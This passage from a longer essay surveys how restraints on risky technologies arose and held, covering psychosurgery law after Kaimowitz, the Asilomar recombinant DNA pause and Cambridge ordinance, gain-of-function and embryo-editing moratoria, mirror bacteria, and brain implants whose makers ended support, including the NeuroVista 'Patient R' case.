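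*Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* lists professional criticism and public opinion among the causes of lobotomy's decline, but concludes that drugs were decisive. The timing supports this. *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, its example of how fiction turned people against lobotomy, came out as a novel in 1962 and as a film in 1975, when the operation was already rare. Oregon passed the first comprehensive American statute on psychosurgery in 1973, which was also too late to have caused the decline.

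The effect of the drugs is harder to separate from the effect of the reports of harm. Once drugs were available, doctors who knew about the damage from surgery had more reason to switch. But Novák and Chrastina (2007), in *History of Neurosurgical Operations for Pychiatric Disorders until 1950*, say that the lack of other treatments led to the abuse of leucotomy even when its adverse effects were well known. This suggests that evidence of harm was not enough by itself to stop the abuse. Chlorpromazine calmed patients, which was much of what hospitals had wanted from surgery, and a doctor could stop prescribing it. It also had serious side effects, some permanent, but those became clear later.

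### Kaimowitz and consent in detention

In the 1960s surgeons turned to much smaller operations, using coordinates to guide a probe to a precise target and destroy a little tissue there. Some researchers wanted to use these methods to prevent violence. In 1967 the neurosurgeons Vernon Mark and William Sweet and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin suggested that diagnosing and treating brain disease might help prevent some of the violence in urban riots. The psychiatrist Peter Breggin warned of a "return of the lobotomy", and the press reported that three prisoners in California had undergone psychosurgery.

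The best-known American court case began with a study at the Lafayette Clinic, a state facility in Detroit. Its doctors planned to compare two treatments for aggression in 24 men whom Michigan held as "criminal sexual psychopaths". One was surgery on the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion, and the other was a drug that acts on male hormones. They found only one suitable candidate for surgery, a man the court called John Doe. Michigan had detained him since 1955, without trying him for the murder and rape of a student nurse. He signed a consent form, and two review committees approved.

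In January 1973, days before surgeons were due to put electrodes in Doe's brain, a lawyer named Gabe Kaimowitz alerted a newspaper and went to court. The publicity led the state to cut off the money and the doctors to drop the study before any judge had ruled on it. The judges still heard the case because the state could have revived the study.

In Wayne County Circuit Court's *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), three judges held that patients detained against their will could not validly consent to experimental psychosurgery. Consent had to meet three requirements, and they thought it failed each one:

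- **Competence.** Even an intelligent patient loses some capacity for such a decision after years in an institution where staff make nearly all the choices.
- **Knowledge.** Doctors knew too little about the operation's effects for any patient to understand the risks.
- **Voluntariness.** Patients wanted to get out, and their release could depend on pleasing the staff. Doe said he had agreed partly to show that he was cooperative.

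The court also found Doe's detention unconstitutional and released him, and once free he withdrew his consent. The clinic's side argued that detained patients could choose, because 13 other inmates had written to refuse surgery. The judges answered that nobody had shown how those refusals came about, or that anyone had tried to get those men to agree.

The judges also argued that the constitutional right to free speech would mean little without the freedom to form ideas, which an operation that dulled memory and emotion could take away. Critics replied that the Constitution protects a competent person's right to choose such a treatment as well as the right to refuse it. This objection is strong, but the ruling on consent does not depend on the constitutional argument.

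The judges said that detained patients might be able to consent to the operation, with suitable review, if it became an accepted procedure and was no longer experimental. The ban did not prevent anyone from meeting this condition, because doctors could gather the evidence from patients who were free to refuse.

### The Oregon and California laws

Oregon and California chose to regulate psychosurgery more generally, and both left it available to adults who could consent.

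| | Oregon, 1973 | California, 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A nine-member state board, including non-specialists | Three doctors, who must all agree; for people held under criminal law, a court |
| Patients who cannot consent | A guardian may consent for them | No surgery |
| Main conditions | Other treatments have failed, and the operation offers hope of saving life, restoring health or relieving suffering | Other suitable treatments have failed, and the patient "critically" needs the operation |

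California also required a 72-hour wait after written consent. Doctors who broke the rules could face a $10,000 penalty or lose their licence.

Patients who wanted treatment and their doctors challenged California's law. One patient was seeking psychosurgery and another had received electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. In *Aden v. Younger* (1976), the California Court of Appeal struck down the law's main provisions. It found the term "critically needed" too vague, objected that doctors had to disclose details of the patient's illness to a relative, and said patients had no adequate hearing.

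The patient seeking psychosurgery, however, lost on the larger question. The court held that a state could require a committee to approve the operation even for a competent volunteer, because it was experimental, hazardous and irreversible, and suing for damages afterwards would be no real remedy. The judges rejected the same requirement for ECT when a competent patient had freely chosen it, because they considered ECT established and less dangerous. California passed a revised law within the year.

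### The National Commission's inquiry

In September 1973 Senator Beall proposed a two-year moratorium on psychosurgery in federally funded facilities while a commission studied the procedure's results. The Senate removed the moratorium on the grounds that Congress did not know enough to justify one, though this lack of knowledge was also the reason for the study. The result depended on who had the burden of proof, as it does with the versions of the precautionary principle.

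Congress kept the study and gave it to the new National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. The Commission counted cutting brain tissue, implanting electrodes and directly stimulating the brain as psychosurgery if the main aim was to change behaviour or emotions. It excluded treatment for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease.

Surgeons in the United States performed about 414 operations a year in the early 1970s, according to an estimate based on a survey of neurosurgeons. Four surgeons performed 48% of the operations reported for 1973, while many others did only one a year. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein reviewed 152 articles on patients' results and found that 54% reported no objective test results. He rated the articles' methods from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), and 41% of the American articles got a 6. Decades after Moniz's first operations, the Commission still had to pay for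 basic studies of how patients fared.

Two teams examined 61 adult psychosurgery patients in total. Hans-Lukas Teuber and Suzanne Corkin led a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studied 34 patients of one surgeon. All underwent cingulotomy, which destroys a small area in the cingulate region of the brain. The team tested 18 patients before and after surgery and the other 16 only afterwards. At Boston University, Allan Mirsky and Maressa Orzack examined 27 patients who had undergone several kinds of operation, and compared them with eight similar patients who had not had surgery.

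In the Boston group, 14 of the 27 patients had very favourable results, and another seven improved moderately. In Teuber's group, nine of the 11 patients with persistent pain got complete or nearly complete relief, and five of the seven with depression got at least partial relief. Results for the group's other 16 patients were mixed. Most tests of thinking and memory showed no loss. The exceptions were a card-sorting task in Boston and a maze that Teuber's patients learned by touch.

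The Commission concluded that no patient had suffered significant impairment from the surgery. This was generous, because three people with no history of seizures had them afterwards, and one needed continuing medication. The studies also had a selection problem, because Mirsky's team depended on surgeons willing to cooperate and on former patients who agreed to take part. Teuber himself thought the surgeons' attention to their patients might explain some of the benefit.

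The legal scholar George Annas made a different objection in *attempted revival of psychosurgery*, arguing that the Commission reached its favourable result only by counting operations for pain, which were less controversial. Pain patients did best in Teuber's study. But Mirsky's patients mostly had depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and about half of them did very well, so leaving out the pain cases would have weakened the finding but not reversed it.

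The Commission decided against a ban because some operations seemed to help and it believed safeguards could prevent misuse. It also thought that excluding detained people, as the Michigan court had done, would unfairly deny them a possible benefit. Jesse Barber, a Black neurosurgeon, had told a conference organised for the Commission that opposition to psychosurgery was keeping minority patients from treatment they might need.

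Psychosurgery was still not "accepted practice", so the Commission recommended that a hospital review board approve each operation. Operations on prisoners, children and patients held against their will would also need court approval and a finding by a national board that the procedure was likely to help. The Commission also wanted a national record of every operation and its results. Commissioner Patricia King agreed that a ban would be wrong but dissented because voluntary patients in mental institutions would not get the same court review.

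The government adopted much less. In the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978), the health secretary declined to seek a law and backed a voluntary committee of professional organisations. He planned to ban psychosurgery on children, prisoners, patients held against their will and anyone unable to consent in federally supported health programmes. The department could lift the ban once there was clearer evidence of safety and benefit, or better ways to protect patients' consent. The ban would have stopped almost no operations, because the federal health service was not performing any psychosurgery and public insurance paid for few operations, if any.

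### Psychiatric brain surgery today

Surgeons still destroy small areas of brain tissue, in cingulotomy and similar operations, to treat a few people with severe OCD or depression whom other treatments have not helped. Some now use focused ultrasound, which heats the tissue through the intact skull, but the lesion is still permanent.

Deep brain stimulation, which doctors can adjust or switch off, has become the main alternative. In 2009 the FDA allowed its use for severe OCD under a humanitarian exemption. The exemption covers devices for small groups of patients and requires evidence of probable benefit, but not the usual proof of effectiveness. Stimulation also lets researchers run a fairer test than Moniz or the Commission could, because they can implant the device in everyone and leave it off in some. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues did this with 90 people with depression and reported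 the results in 2017. After six months, 20% of those receiving stimulation had responded, compared with 17% of those whose device was off. About half had responded after two years, but everyone was receiving stimulation by then, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the device.

Brain stimulators face stricter review under American law than surgery that cuts brain tissue. The health secretary noted in 1978 that operations, unlike drugs and devices, had no established procedure for judging whether they were safe and effective. A surgeon can try a new pattern of cuts without FDA permission, but the maker of a brain stimulator needs it. Stimulation gets the stricter review even though it is more reversible, but its patients also depend on the manufacturer to keep supporting the device.

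### Whether the limit held

The old lobotomy has not come back. American surgeons performed an average of more than 2,000 lobotomies a year in the decade after 1945, but by the early 1970s they performed only about 400 psychosurgical operations of any kind a year. Most of this decline came before the court rulings and state laws, which limited a practice that was already smaller and more precise.

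The limit would probably not have held in the United States without a substitute treatment. Doctors in Britain, the Soviet Union and America all defended psychosurgery as a last resort, a defence that is weaker when another treatment works. The patients whom drugs did not help give a rough idea of what would have happened without a substitute. Surgeons continued to operate on them despite what people knew about lobotomy, and the Commission thought surgeons should be allowed to. There were few such patients by the 1970s, but before chlorpromazine they would have filled whole wards.

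The Soviet ban is the main evidence that psychosurgery could be restricted without a drug to replace it, since the ban began more than a year before any psychiatrist had chlorpromazine. But the Soviet state ran the hospitals and could dismiss doctors who had performed the operation. Most American psychosurgery took place in private practice, where the health department had no clear power to stop it.

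## Moratoria in biology: recombinant DNA, dangerous pathogens, embryo editing and mirror life

Much of America's academic biology, unlike private psychosurgery, depended on money from the federal health department, so the department could set terms for research on recombinant DNA. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They then put it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the DNA as it multiplies. Biologists voluntarily paused some of these experiments in 1974, and the department's National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for them in 1976. People who propose moratoria on other technologies cite this precedent more than any other. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, compared it with preparations for the risks of AI.

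### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 could make hamster cells grow out of control, and some scientists suspected that it might cause cancer in people. Mertz described her plan on a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg in alarm. Cobb (2025) writes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg dismissed the worry at first but gave up the experiment a few months later.

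Biologists at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks of recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms. That summer a team including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer got *E. coli* to copy frog genes, which showed that the technique worked across very different species.

Berg led the Academy's committee, which published a letter in *Science* in July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria a type of drug resistance they did not already have, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The committee also called for an international meeting to decide what to do next.

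The letter called for a moratorium before anyone had been hurt, and nobody could punish a scientist who ignored it. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say that the moratorium was "universally observed". Both helped to organise the meeting that followed, and no one was inspecting laboratories, so the claim is hard to check.

### How Asilomar matched precautions to risk

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with lawyers, journalists and officials present. The scientists had very little data on the hazards. Most agreed that the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precaution and a class of experiments to postpone.

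| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, host bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
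| High | Making a very virulent germ resistant to a useful antibiotic | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |
| Too dangerous for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs | Postpone |

The most important idea was to use weakened host bacteria. Geneticists could breed strains that would die outside the laboratory, so any that got past the filters and airlocks would probably do no harm. Participants expected such strains to make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

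A complete ban would have prevented biologists from learning whether a ban was necessary, because they had to make *E. coli* carrying new DNA before they could test how it behaved. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the meeting and asked how anyone could determine the real danger without experimenting and taking some small risk. Containment let biologists do the experiments while limiting the damage from a mistake, and staged deployment aims to do the same for a product. The participants also wanted yearly meetings to reassess the risks, because they expected some to turn out smaller than they feared.

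### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

In June 1976 NIH turned the Asilomar scheme into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one built for epidemic germs. At first the guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH funding (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Other federal agencies soon required them too. Companies without federal grants were exempt, though most chose to comply.

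By 1978, NIH's advisers had concluded that the rules were stricter than necessary. The revised rules included a procedure for further changes, which required NIH to publish each proposal at least 30 days before an open committee meeting. NIH also added 14 members to the committee, six of them from outside biology. In 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies, and in 1981 it exempted work with the strain from the rules.

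That year David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, and another scientist proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

NIH could relax the rules because biologists had learned more. They discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium was unlikely to make a working animal protein by accident. They also found that species exchange DNA in nature. Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments in 20 years with no documented hazard to public health, and that the people who had seen no risk at all were right.

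The pause was still defensible, since nobody could have known this in 1974 and the moratorium lasted only about seven months. The greater burden came afterwards, from several years of containment rules that many experiments did not need. Experiments in those years caused no known harm, but that does not show what would have happened without the rules. Most later experiments, however, had no special restrictions and caused no known harm either.

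### The Cambridge moratorium

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered its own halt just after NIH issued its guidelines. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and some of its own biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought the university for years, held public hearings. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that Vellucci changed the question from national research policy to local public health. Vellucci asked why Harvard should do this work in one of the country's most crowded cities, and what would go into the sewers.

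In July 1976 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Scheffler says the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time by a left-wing scientists' group, says it covered only experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment.

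The council asked a board of residents to recommend what to do next. Cambridge Day, a local news site, reported in 2026 that the board's seven members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician. None had experience of biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. All seven agreed that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions.

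The council voted 9 to 0 in February 1977 to write these recommendations into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the guidelines to everyone in the city, including companies, and prohibited the most hazardous experiments. Laboratories had to check whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' bodies. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. If NIH later decided that an experiment needed less containment, a city committee still had to approve the change.

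The law hindered researchers. Harvard biologists had to borrow space in other laboratories while theirs was under construction, and Baltimore, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the city forbade experiments NIH allowed.

Companies came to see an advantage in the rules. When Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge partly because the city had already had its dispute over the work, while neighbouring towns might still restrict it. The council had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules a year after passing them, and Biogen helped to write new ones. It accepted inspections and fees but resisted an annual review of its permit, which could have closed a plant it had spent millions on. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the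 plan, and the city refused a permit and seemed ready to consider a ban. The company eventually moved to Cambridge.

About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. The rules are only part of the reason, since the companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, but the rules clearly did not drive the industry away.

### Why the pause held, and what its organisers left out

In 1974 few laboratories could do these experiments, many depended on public grants, and nobody had a product to sell. Berg's committee asked for a narrow halt that would last until the meeting. Such episodes are uncommon. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six that seemed somewhat similar to AI development. It lists factors that make self-governance more likely, including a small field, obvious risks and a government that looks ready to step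 in. The last factor was present in 1977, when members of Congress introduced bills that ranged from requiring licences to imposing a complete moratorium. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

Commercial interest quickly weakened these conditions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The application named Cohen and Boyer as the inventors, and both had signed the letter calling for the pause. Berg knew of the application before Asilomar and worried that publicity about it would derail the safety discussion. Cohen later defended the patent as a way to make companies follow the NIH guidelines, because Stanford could require this of anyone who wanted a licence.

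In 1977 a researcher in a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues learned of the breach in February but kept working with the bacteria before destroying them. An observer in Herbert Boyer's laboratory around that time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Boyer's company, Genentech, found a lawful way around the guidelines. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory because a fragment of human DNA might carry something unknown. Genentech's partners instead built the gene from chemicals, which removed that hazard because they knew exactly what was in it. The company had bacteria making insulin in 1978.

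The organisers of the Asilomar meeting deliberately kept weapons off the agenda. One working group there wanted an international treaty to prohibit altering microbes for military use. Baltimore told the meeting that recombinant DNA might be the most potent technique available for biological warfare, but that they had not come to discuss it. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA. In 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on weapons work to its guidelines, reasoning that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed, already covered such work.

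Few people outside science had a say. Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control of the research, but decided against it. Berg and Singer defended the narrow agenda in 1995, saying that time was short and that genetic engineering of people was too remote to discuss usefully. That is a fair reason to limit a short meeting to laboratory safety, but the Cambridge board showed that residents could deal with the safety question too.

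Critics were still making this complaint in 2025. That February, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary and produced 27 recommendations, which they called "entreaties". GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that 49 organisations signed a statement disputing the meeting's democratic legitimacy.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

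Some virologists do gain-of-function research, making viruses more contagious or more harmful to learn how this might happen naturally. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year.

In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This halted 21 projects, though NIH let 10 of them resume before the pause ended. Funding was to restart once the government had a new policy for reviewing the research. The health department adopted one in December 2017, under which a panel judged each proposal before the government funded it.

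The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, partly because few met the definition. During the Covid-19 pandemic, critics accused NIH of having paid for gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, and NIH officials replied that the work did not meet the policy's definition. Recombinant DNA was easier to regulate in this respect, because a biologist knows whether she is joining DNA from two organisms, but she is often experimenting on a virus to find out whether a change will make it more dangerous.

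In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", at least until the White House science office wrote a replacement policy. The office missed its 120-day deadline that September. Scientists could do nothing themselves to meet this condition for resuming their suspended projects. The order also ended federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, but those countries can still fund it themselves.

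### Heritable embryo editing

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it practical to edit human embryos. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change to later generations. Baltimore chaired the committee that organised an international summit on embryo editing in Washington in December 2015. The committee concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the use. It supported continued laboratory research.

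No one was responsible for deciding when society had reached a consensus, or for stopping a scientist who went ahead without one. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

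In 2019 Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists responded in *Nature* by calling for a fixed moratorium, perhaps of five years, after which each country would decide for itself. In May 2025 three organisations representing the gene and cell therapy field asked for ten years. A fixed period avoids the problem of judging consensus, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned enough. Companies can also plan more easily for the end of the ban.

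National laws have so far limited embryo editing more than the international statements have. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos. In the United States, Congress has barred the FDA since 2015 from considering applications for trials. Neither measure prevents privately funded laboratory work, and in 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, which had raised about $30 million, announced plans to research embryo editing. NIH had the most control over recombinant DNA research when it was paying for it, and it has no such control over these companies.

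He Jiankui's experiment showed that one scientist could break the limit on embryo editing, but also that editing an embryo is much easier than turning the result into a treatment. A clinic that wants to sell such a treatment needs doctors, patients and a government that will tolerate it, which is why the limit has mostly held.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

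The scientists feared that human, animal and plant immune systems, which work by fitting the shapes of natural molecules, would fail to recognise such a bacterium. The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria would probably be unable to attack it, but it could still grow on nutrients that have no left or right form. If it escaped, it might cause lethal infections in many species and spread without limit. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away, and some of them had been working towards it. They recommended that nobody build one, and that funders refuse to support such work, unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

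The limit on mirror life comes at an earlier stage of development than the others described here. It has also required the least sacrifice so far, because no patient depends on mirror bacteria and no company sells them. The Collingridge dilemma is weaker here than usual, because the warning rests on what biologists already know about immunity and ecology. They can test parts of the warning safely by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

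It is difficult to decide where mirror-life research should stop. Mirror proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in cells, would make them much cheaper to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. A ban on only the finished mirror bacterium would take effect after laboratories had acquired most of the skills and tools needed to make one.

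Discussion has moved on to laboratory rules. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*, commented on a workshop about how to handle the biosafety and security risks. Biosafety Now, which campaigns against dangerous virus research, complains in its post *spineless again* that the 2025 Asilomar meeting agreed on the threat from mirror life but not on that from enhanced pathogens, which are already in freezers. One possible reason, consistent with the Collingridge dilemma, is that virologists have built careers and laboratories on work with enhanced pathogens.

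### A wider sample of abandoned technologies

These cases are well known partly because people argued about them so much, and they may not be typical. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collects others in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In these cases, someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then choose promising ones and study how much value was lost and what caused the restraint.

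Possible examples of technologies and practices that society has restrained include American nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), ozone-destroying CFCs, human genetic engineering, airships, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Several show that ordinary laws and professional pressure can hold back a technology for decades. Opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even small outdoor geoengineering experiments. No American reactor ordered after 1978 entered service until 2023.

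The main objection is that cost explains some of these cases better than restraint does. American reactors ran far over budget, electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities expected, and gas became cheap. Defenders of the nuclear example answer that safety regulation caused much of the expense. Both can be true, but then it is unclear how much value anyone gave up. Airships fit the definition poorly, because the danger fell on their own passengers and aeroplanes were faster. Governments phased out CFCs once manufacturers had substitutes, much as hospitals gave up lobotomy once they had chlorpromazine. Geoengineering offers little private profit, so companies were less tempted to pursue it.

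Cases selected because people gave up a technology can show that restraint is possible, but not how often attempts at restraint succeed. Estimating the success rate also requires counting the failures, some of which stay hidden for a long time. The Soviet Union, for example, ran its biological weapons programme for almost two decades after signing the convention that banned it.

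## Brain implants whose makers closed or ended support

The moratoria in biology stopped experiments before anyone depended on the results. People who already have an implant are in a harder position when its maker stops supporting it. Second Sight, Autonomic Technologies and NeuroVista stopped supporting devices that were still inside their users. Two of the three products ended for lack of money rather than because of evidence of harm, and the reason the third company closed is less clear.

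### The Argus II retinal implant

Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II for people who had lost their sight to retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the eye's light-sensing cells. A camera on a pair of glasses sends images to 60 electrodes on the retina, which stimulate nerve cells that still work. European regulators approved the device in 2011, and the FDA approved it in 2013 under the humanitarian exemption it had already used for deep brain stimulation in OCD.

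The device restored only crude vision. In a trial with 30 patients, 96% became better at locating objects, 57% at judging movement and 23% at telling which way a pattern of lines ran, according to *Visual Neurorestoration* (2025). *Brain-computer interface commercialization* (2026) describes a user who could make out a singer on a stage and the stripes of a pedestrian crossing. Over five years, 12 of the 30 patients had a total of 24 serious adverse events, many of them treatable.

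Second Sight began phasing out the Argus II in 2019 and paused technical support in 2020. More than 350 people had received one. Fierce Biotech attributes the decision to financial trouble that nearly put the company out of business, and BBC's *Bionic eyes* adds that Second Sight wanted to concentrate on a brain implant instead. Users could still see with the device until it broke, but they could not get it repaired, and some went blind again. *An update on visual prosthesis* (2023) puts the device's working life at around five years, so most users could expect a breakdown.

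Ross Doerr, one of the users, said on the radio programme Science Friday that Second Sight had promised lifetime support, which he had learned "means the life of the company making the promise". In 2022 Second Sight merged with a company developing drug-delivery implants. Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics* describes how a subsidiary, Cortigent, took over the brain implant. Research on that implant therefore continued after support had ended for people who had bought the earlier product.

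### The cluster headache stimulator

Cluster headaches are attacks of extreme pain around one eye, which can come several times a day. Autonomic Technologies made a small stimulator that surgeons implanted through the mouth, next to a group of nerve cells behind the cheek. When an attack began, the patient held a remote controller against the cheek to switch on the stimulation.

The treatment worked for many people. The company reported pain relief within 15 minutes in 67.1% of treated attacks (Bionity, *ATI Neurostimulation System shown to be effective in treating cluster headache*, 2013). In a later trial with 93 patients, Peter Goadsby and colleagues reported relief in about 62% of attacks with real stimulation and 39% with a sham treatment. The company had closed by the time *The Lancet Neurology* published those results in late 2019.

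That November, the trade newsletter Neurotech Reports wrote that the causes were not publicly known, though some insiders suspected problems with European regulators. A year later the newsletter blamed "regulatory fraud". In October 2020 it reported that, according to a European doctor who had implanted the device, patients were having devastating attacks because they could not get simple spare parts. The implant did not work without the controller, so a patient could lose the treatment even though nothing inside the body had failed.

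Another company, Unity HA, bought the intellectual property and planned to revive the product. A revival can help existing patients, but buying intellectual property does not by itself oblige the new owner to repair the old devices.

### NeuroVista's seizure-warning trial

NeuroVista, a Seattle company, developed an implant to warn people with epilepsy before a seizure. Surgeons laid 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain and ran wires under the skin to a transmitter in the chest. Lights on a handheld unit showed whether the chance of a seizure was low, moderate or high.

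Three hospitals in Melbourne enrolled 15 adults between March 2010 and June 2011. All had between two and 12 disabling seizures a month that drugs did not control. At first the device only recorded brain activity, which researchers used to fit an algorithm to each patient. Patients received warnings only if their algorithm did better than chance and indicated a high risk before more than 65% of their seizures.

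The neurologist Mark Cook and colleagues published the results in 2013. Eleven patients' algorithms met the standard, three failed, and one patient had the device removed before it had recorded enough data. There were 11 device-related adverse events in the first four months, two of them serious, and another two serious events during the first year. The researchers found no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life after four months of follow-up. With so few patients, however, a large benefit to one person could easily fail to show up in the average, or be cancelled out by harm to another.

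Two participants' stories suggest that this may have happened. In the New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021), Rita Leggett describes having roughly weekly seizures for most of her adult life. With the implant, she took medication whenever the warning light came on, and the seizures stopped. Hannah Galvin's light flashed constantly because the device was correctly detecting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed and was relieved when surgeons removed the device.

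NeuroVista spent $70 million on the technology and the trial, then failed to find more investors and closed in 2013. Leggett's doctors let her keep the implant as long as they could, but nobody would be able to help if the battery ran out or a wire broke.

### Patient R and the right to keep an implant

Leggett is the "Patient R" of a 2023 article by the philosophers Frederic Gilbert and Marcello Ienca, written with Cook. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) summarises her account and the argument the article bases on it. She and her husband considered a second mortgage to pay for the device. She eventually agreed to have it removed, and described switching it off as the start of a period of mourning. *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* (Wright, 2023) quotes her at 62, still describing the device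 as "a part of me".

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook argue that the implant changed Leggett's abilities and sense of self so much that a new, "symbiotic" person existed after surgery. In their view, the earlier person's consent to the implant does not cover removing it from the later person, so doctors must ask again. Removing the device under pressure may violate two proposed rights, to mental integrity and to psychological continuity, meaning a stable sense of oneself over time. Ienca has compared such a removal to taking out an organ without consent.

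One person's testimony is good evidence that losing an implant can cause lasting grief, but little evidence of how often this happens. Gilbert first contacted Leggett two years after her device was removed, so he could not compare her answers with any from before the surgery. He had interviewed six of the 15 participants for an earlier study. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) report in *Embodiment and Estrangement* that four of the six felt more confident or in control with the device, one ignored its signals, and another felt she had lost control. Only one of the six described the device as having become part of her. They warn that the findings do not generalise, and that a first-person account cannot establish whether a person's sense of having changed is accurate.

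The claim that the implant made Leggett a new person is also the hardest part of the argument to defend. People say that a marriage or a religious conversion made them someone new, and nobody concludes that their earlier contracts have lapsed. *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (2024), which Ienca co-wrote, tries to make the case less dependent on one theory of the mind by considering the implant first as part of Leggett's mind and then as only a support for it. According to an accompanying BMJ blog post, removal violated her psychological continuity either way.

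A surgeon must get fresh consent from a competent adult before any new operation, including the removal of a brain implant. This protection matters when doctors and patients disagree. In one trial of deep brain stimulation for depression, a woman became suicidal after surgery, and her doctors wanted to remove the implant. She refused, hoping it might still help, and they told her she was not competent to decide.

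Leggett could also have refused removal, but she would then have had an implant that nobody maintained. She needed someone with a duty to keep it working, and a right against removal does not create that duty. Living with the device helped her to recognise the feelings that come before a seizure, and she now takes medication when she notices them. By 2021 she was free of seizures without the device, though she said she would love to have another.

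### What removal does to a patient

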